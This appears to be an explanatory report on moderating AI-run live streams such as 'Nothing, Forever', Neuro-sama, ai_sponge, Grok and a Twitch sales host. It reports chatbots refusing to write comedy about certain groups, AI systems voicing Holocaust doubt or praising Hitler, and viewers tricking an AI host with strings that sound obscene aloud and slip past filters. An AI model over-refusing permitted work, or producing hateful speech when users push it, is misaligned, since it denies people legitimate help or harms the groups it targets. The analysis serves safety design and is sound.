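According to OpenAI's current guide, a developer can now request moderation scores in the same call that generates the text, and the response includes scores for both the prompt and the output. This would have suited "Nothing, Forever" better than the separate moderation endpoint, which is still available and free.

Developers still have to request moderation scores, however. Otherwise the model returns only its text, much as GPT-3 did in 2023. Even when they request scores, the model writes as usual and returns the text whatever the scores are. OpenAI tells developers to check the results before showing anything to a user, and to treat them as signals rather than an automatic decision to block.

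The check can also fail, returning an error instead of scores, and the developer's program then has to handle an unchecked text. For an unattended show, the safe choice is to discard the scene. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the classifier and warns that developers who set their own score limits may need to adjust them.

Timing matters most for programs that stream their text, receiving it piece by piece while the model is still writing, because the scores arrive only after the full output is ready. If a show voiced each line as it came in, Larry could be halfway through his routine before the program received any score. "Nothing, Forever" could have avoided this by waiting for the complete script and its scores before starting the scene.

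## The show's return and the moderation of AI-run streams, 2023 to 2026

### The promised safeguards

On 18 February 2023, two days before the suspension was due to end, Hartle told Peters what Mismatch Media was doing to prevent a repeat. It was testing OpenAI's moderation endpoint, which it had wrongly believed was already running. The team was looking for false negatives, hateful scripts that the classifier lets through. "So far, it looks really good," Hartle said, without giving any numbers.

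Mismatch Media had planned but not yet added a second check, which would send the show's scripts to an OpenAI language model with a series of questions about them, because such models were the best available tool for understanding ordinary language. Hartle also described an internal "safety council slash team" that would work to keep precautions up to date as the technology changed. He didn't say who was on it or whether it could take the show off the air.

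A second check helps most when it fails on different scripts from the first. In the earlier invented example, the unfiltered show airs a hateful set every 50 days on average, and a filter that misses 26% of these sets lengthens the average gap to about 192 days. If a language model used as the second check also missed 26%, independently of the filter, the gap would be about 740 days. But both checks would probably be weak on the same scripts, such as those that insult a group only by implication. If the second check missed half of what the first let through, the gap would be about 385 days.

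When Peters asked how Mismatch Media made sure its guardrails worked, Hartle admitted that the team could not guarantee it, citing "an inherent uncertainty" in generative media. He was right, because a show with no planned end will eventually air something hateful if its filter misses anything.

He also hoped to bring back the shelved system that let viewers influence the story. Peters was sceptical and worried that viewers would get the show to produce abuse, as users had done with Microsoft's chatbot Tay. The system would have added a risk that the show didn't have in February, when viewers couldn't prompt Larry.

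### A new cast

The show returned on 8 March, two weeks after its suspension ended. Gizmodo's *AI Seinfeld Show ‘Nothing, Forever’ Gets Un-Cancelled*, published just before the restart, expressed hope that Larry Feinberg had learned his lesson, but the character was no longer in the show.

The new lead was Leo Borges, a man in glasses who still looked a little like Jerry Seinfeld. He opened each episode by writing a post for his blog, Borges's Boredom Board, instead of doing stand-up. Kotaku reported that he wrote about the meaning of "the early bird gets the worm" and about wanting crispy bacon. Nick Sterling and Kelly Coffee replaced the Kramer and Elaine characters. The new George, Manfred Freeman, hadn't yet appeared. The characters talked a lot about a pizza place they never visited.

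Many fans hated the new version. Kotaku found about 2,600 people watching shortly after the return, and viewers on Twitch and Discord were asking for Larry. One said the humour had come from comparing the AI characters with the *Seinfeld* originals, and the new characters were too nondescript for that. According to 404 Media, some fans rebuilt the first version and streamed it unofficially in a Discord chat for a while. Habersberger accepted that many fans felt the makers had "murdered these characters" without giving them a funeral.

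He also said that he couldn't tell them why the characters had changed. 404 Media presumed a dispute over intellectual property. That is plausible, because the new cast was clearly designed not to parody *Seinfeld*, and a legal settlement could explain his silence. But the official *Seinfeld* Twitter account had linked to the stream during the first season, which doesn't suggest an angry rights holder. The makers may have wanted to drop Larry after February, but that alone wouldn't explain why they replaced the other three too.

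The new format was not obviously safer, since a blog post is still a monologue.

### The refrigerator loop

In the autumn of 2023, Hartle estimated the usual audience at 30 to 70 concurrent viewers, some of whom left the show on while they slept. Around 26 October, the show got stuck in a loop. One character walked endlessly into a closed refrigerator while another stood pinned against it, a third kept sitting down and standing up in the living room, and nobody spoke. 404 Media reported that the loop had lasted at least five days and that a few hundred people had come to watch, far more than usual. Fans on Discord wrote eulogies and messaged the moderators. The loop ended on the evening of 30 October.

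Mismatch Media doesn't seem to have explained the fault. It hurt nobody, but it shows how long the channel could malfunction before anyone stepped in. A moderation filter would not have caught it, because it scores text and the stuck scene had none. The show needed a much simpler safeguard, such as a program that restarts the scene after ten minutes without dialogue.

In February, Hartle had told Peters that the show was "very expensive" and would run as long as it made economic sense. He also hoped to open a platform for other creators within six to twelve months. By autumn, Habersberger would say only that the pair had plans for more AI-generated shows.

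"Nothing, Forever" was still streaming around the clock in April 2026, to an average of eight or nine viewers and a peak of 19. There don't seem to be any reports of a second suspension. This is only weak evidence that the new safeguards work, because Twitch relies partly on viewers to report violations, and a hateful scene could now air with almost nobody watching.

### Do filters spoil the comedy?

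Kotaku thought the second season felt "neutered". The cast, the format and the link to *Seinfeld* had all changed at the same time as the filter, and fans mostly complained about those changes, so the filter may not have been the cause. Hartle had told Peters that he didn't expect moderation to change the show's tone.

The comedians in *A Robot Walks into a Bar* make a better case against filtering. For the study, Google DeepMind researchers ran workshops in 2023 with 20 professionals who already used AI in their work. Each spent about 45 minutes writing material with a chatbot, usually ChatGPT or Google's Bard, and then answered questions about it. One participant compared the results to "cruise ship comedy material from the 1950s, but a bit less racist". The chatbots averaged 54.6 on a standard index of how well a tool supports creative work, where 90 is excellent and 50 is mediocre.

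Their more serious complaint was that the chatbots refused to write about certain groups at all. Participants called this censorship and argued that it erased minorities from comedy while leaving mainstream views in place. The researchers distinguish harmful speech from language that seems offensive but mocks the powerful, or that minorities use about themselves. Telling them apart requires knowing who is speaking, to whom and where, and a chatbot usually lacks that information.

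Twitch makes a similar distinction for human streamers. Its rules allow satire that uses irony or exaggeration to expose abusive behaviour, provided the context is clear, and its staff consider whether a speaker belongs to the group in question. Either defence would have been hard to apply to Larry's set, because it didn't expose anything and Larry has no identity beyond a name and a voice.

The comedians' complaint also applies less directly to "Nothing, Forever." The comedians were using chatbots whose training had made them cautious, and that caution could affect every line. The moderation endpoint only accepts or rejects a finished script, so it doesn't change the jokes that pass.

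Wrongly rejecting a script also does little harm in an endless show, because the software can request another scene, whereas a comedian who loses a good joke has lost real work. Mahomed and colleagues' audit of generated television found that the endpoint flagged 18% of scripts. Even at that rate, GPT-3 would need to write only about 22% more scripts to fill the day.

But the rejected scenes would not be a random sample. A classifier that reacts to the word "gay" would remove gay characters more often than straight ones, and after a few thousand episodes the show would have the same gap the comedians complained about. The makers could look for this by reading a few dozen rejected scripts a week, which is feasible for a small team, unlike reading every script. Filtering with this check seems much better than running without a filter, since nobody reads the scripts before they air.

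### Neuro-sama, ai_sponge and Grok

Neuro-sama, another AI performer, began streaming on Twitch in December 2022 as an anime-style character that plays games and talks to viewers. Twitch suspended its channel for two weeks in January 2023 for hateful conduct, about a month before it suspended "Nothing, Forever" for the same length of time. Twitch didn't publicly identify the remark responsible. In the most notorious clip from the preceding weeks, Neuro-sama expressed doubt about the Holocaust after a viewer brought it up. In this case the trigger was probably the audience, who chose the subjects, though the model still produced the answers.

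The audience played an even larger part in ai_sponge, a parody of the cartoon *SpongeBob SquarePants* that launched on 5 March 2023, three days before "Nothing, Forever" returned. Viewers suggested topics through Discord, and the anonymous owner passed them straight to the software without restrictions, which was a fault in the configuration. The characters were soon discussing sex, drug misuse and tax fraud on a channel advertised as suitable for teenagers. Twitch took it down within 48 hours. It came back, expanded to YouTube and eventually lost its channels on both sites.

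The closest parallel to the makers' two explanations comes from outside streaming, in the case of Grok, the chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on X. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI apologised and blamed an update to the code around the chatbot. It said the update, which was live for 16 hours, had made Grok prone to echoing users' posts, including extremist ones, and that the underlying language model was not at fault.

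xAI blamed its configuration from the start, whereas Mismatch Media had first blamed a model and later its own set-up. But xAI's account doesn't entirely rule out a fault in the model. The update included instructions to be unafraid of offending people who are politically correct, and a model that praises Hitler under such instructions has a problem of its own. Ouyang and colleagues had found in 2022 that training a model to follow instructions can make it more toxic when the instructions call for toxic output.

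### Ottilie and the fallback problem

A more recent Twitch channel has a fuller set of checks. *Ottilie* (Chen, 2026) describes its animated sales host, which runs with no human operator. Chen founded the company behind it, ModelsLive, which first trained the host to sell skincare in Chinese live streams. On Twitch, the host chats with viewers in English and promotes the company's AI product.

Because the host read viewers' messages aloud, several accounts on the first night sent it strings of letters that meant nothing in writing but sounded obscene when spoken. Others used no banned words but asked it to repeat a phrase many times or to "talk dirty". Chen later ran three of the trick messages through the test tool for AutoMod, Twitch's automatic chat filter. AutoMod caught none of them, even on its strictest settings, because it evaluates a message's written meaning.

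Chen added two checks. One drops unsafe messages before they reach the model. The other screens everything the host could say aloud, including the model's replies, viewers' names, messages the host reads out and the fallback lines it uses when the model is busy or unavailable.

Checking the fallback lines matters because a backup is easy to forget. "Nothing, Forever" switched models at short notice, and neither model had a working check. Ottilie falls back on 195 prepared two-line segments, which are much less likely to contain a surprise but still go through the same check as everything else. If Mismatch Media had also put a check just before the speech service, it would have covered the replacement model, Curie, without anyone having to remember it.

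The check is fairly crude. It uses lists of banned terms and patterns, and ignores spaces and punctuation when matching longer terms so that viewers can't evade it by spacing out the letters. It matches short terms only as whole words, because an earlier version blocked ordinary messages containing "join". Larry's set had no slurs or obscenities, so a list like this would probably have let it through. The moderation endpoint would have had a better chance of catching it, but would probably miss an obscenity that can be heard only when the text is read aloud, so a careful developer would use both.

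Fast replies are harder to check because Ottilie starts speaking each sentence as soon as the model finishes it, so the check can't wait for the whole reply. Speaking sentence by sentence is one of several changes that cut the delay before a reply from about 40 seconds to about 10. On "Nothing, Forever", the check could have waited because no viewer was expecting an answer.

Chen also limited the host's wait for the model to 45 seconds. When the graphics processor ran out of memory during a live broadcast, one viewer got no answer and the show carried on. A similar limit might have kept "Nothing, Forever" from getting stuck at the refrigerator for five days. Chen doesn't report how much unsafe material the two checks catch, or how often they block something harmless.

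### Platform rules in 2026

At the end of 2025, Twitch's Community Guidelines had no section on AI-run or automated channels. The general rules applied to them, including the one that prohibits hateful conduct regardless of intent, and streamers were responsible for everything on their channels.

The guidelines make an allowance for streamers who act in good faith to remove abuse from "third parties and external sources". That wording might cover a language model rented from OpenAI, but the tools Twitch mentions, such as AutoMod and channel bans, are for controlling viewers. Twitch (2018) had taken the same approach to viewers who abuse text-to-speech, making the streamer responsible but asking only for a good-faith effort, such as a word filter or a delay. Even if the allowance did cover language models, Mismatch Media would have had a weak claim to it, because it sincerely believed that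 it had a filter but had never checked.

Twitch evidently doesn't apply its ban on "randomized video content that you can not control" to generated shows, although the wording seems to cover them. The example it gives is a site that connects strangers by webcam, and it has let "Nothing, Forever" run for years. The guidelines also advise streamers who are unsure about a video to review it privately before airing it, which the makers of a round-the-clock show can't do.

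Until February 2026, a temporary suspension from Twitch shut a user out of the whole platform. Twitch now has separate suspensions for streaming and chatting, as Gülen (2026) reported in *Twitch splits penalties into “streaming” and chatting” bans*. The change makes little difference to a show like "Nothing, Forever", which would lose its broadcast under either system.

Twitch's chief executive, Dan Clancy, has presented live streaming as a refuge from AI, calling it a format that "keeps humans at the centre" (quoted in Mc Gillion, 2026, *Twitch CEO says AI can assist streamers, not replace them*). Twitch itself uses AI to read transcripts of streams and judge whether they suit advertisers, according to The Express Tribune's *Twitch faces criticism after CEO reveals that platform uses AI* (2026). The same technique could presumably flag a set like Larry's, although its reported purpose is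 advertising, not enforcement.

Kick, a rival site with a reputation for looser rules, has dealt with AI more directly. It revised its guidelines on 19 March 2026, and Murko (2026) reported in *Kick updates Community Guidelines for 2026* that they now allow AI-generated content on certain conditions. Streamers need permission to simulate another person's presence or endorsement, and they must label anything that mimics reality, either in the stream's title or on screen. A blocky cartoon sitcom like "Nothing, Forever" would probably not need the label.

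Kick also holds channel owners responsible for everything they stream, but unlike Twitch it considers their intent and how they react at the time. Murko adds that its moderators consider whether a violation was accidental and whether the streamer had taken precautions. Mismatch Media might have got a shorter suspension under these rules because the offence was clearly an accident, though the missing filter would have counted against the company.

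On 7 September 2026, the streamer N3on announced his "last stream as a human being" and said that an AI version of him, powered by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and the video company Higgsfield, would stream endlessly on Kick. Ocho (2026), in *N3on Launches 24/7 AI-Generated Stream of Himself*, reported that X users had added a note correcting his claim to be the first AI streamer, pointing to Neuro-sama. After a backlash, N3on told viewers that "it's not AI", but also said that people were still fixing a few things. He didn't explain how this fitted with his announcement. If the stream was a realistic AI copy of him, Kick's rules required a clear label, and an on-air denial would not have met that requirement.

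N3on had also asked viewers not to make him do anything that could get him jailed, and said he was going to bed. Kick can consider a streamer's reaction only if the streamer is awake, so an overnight AI stream depends on whatever checks its makers set up beforehand. Ocho's report doesn't mention any checks of this kind.
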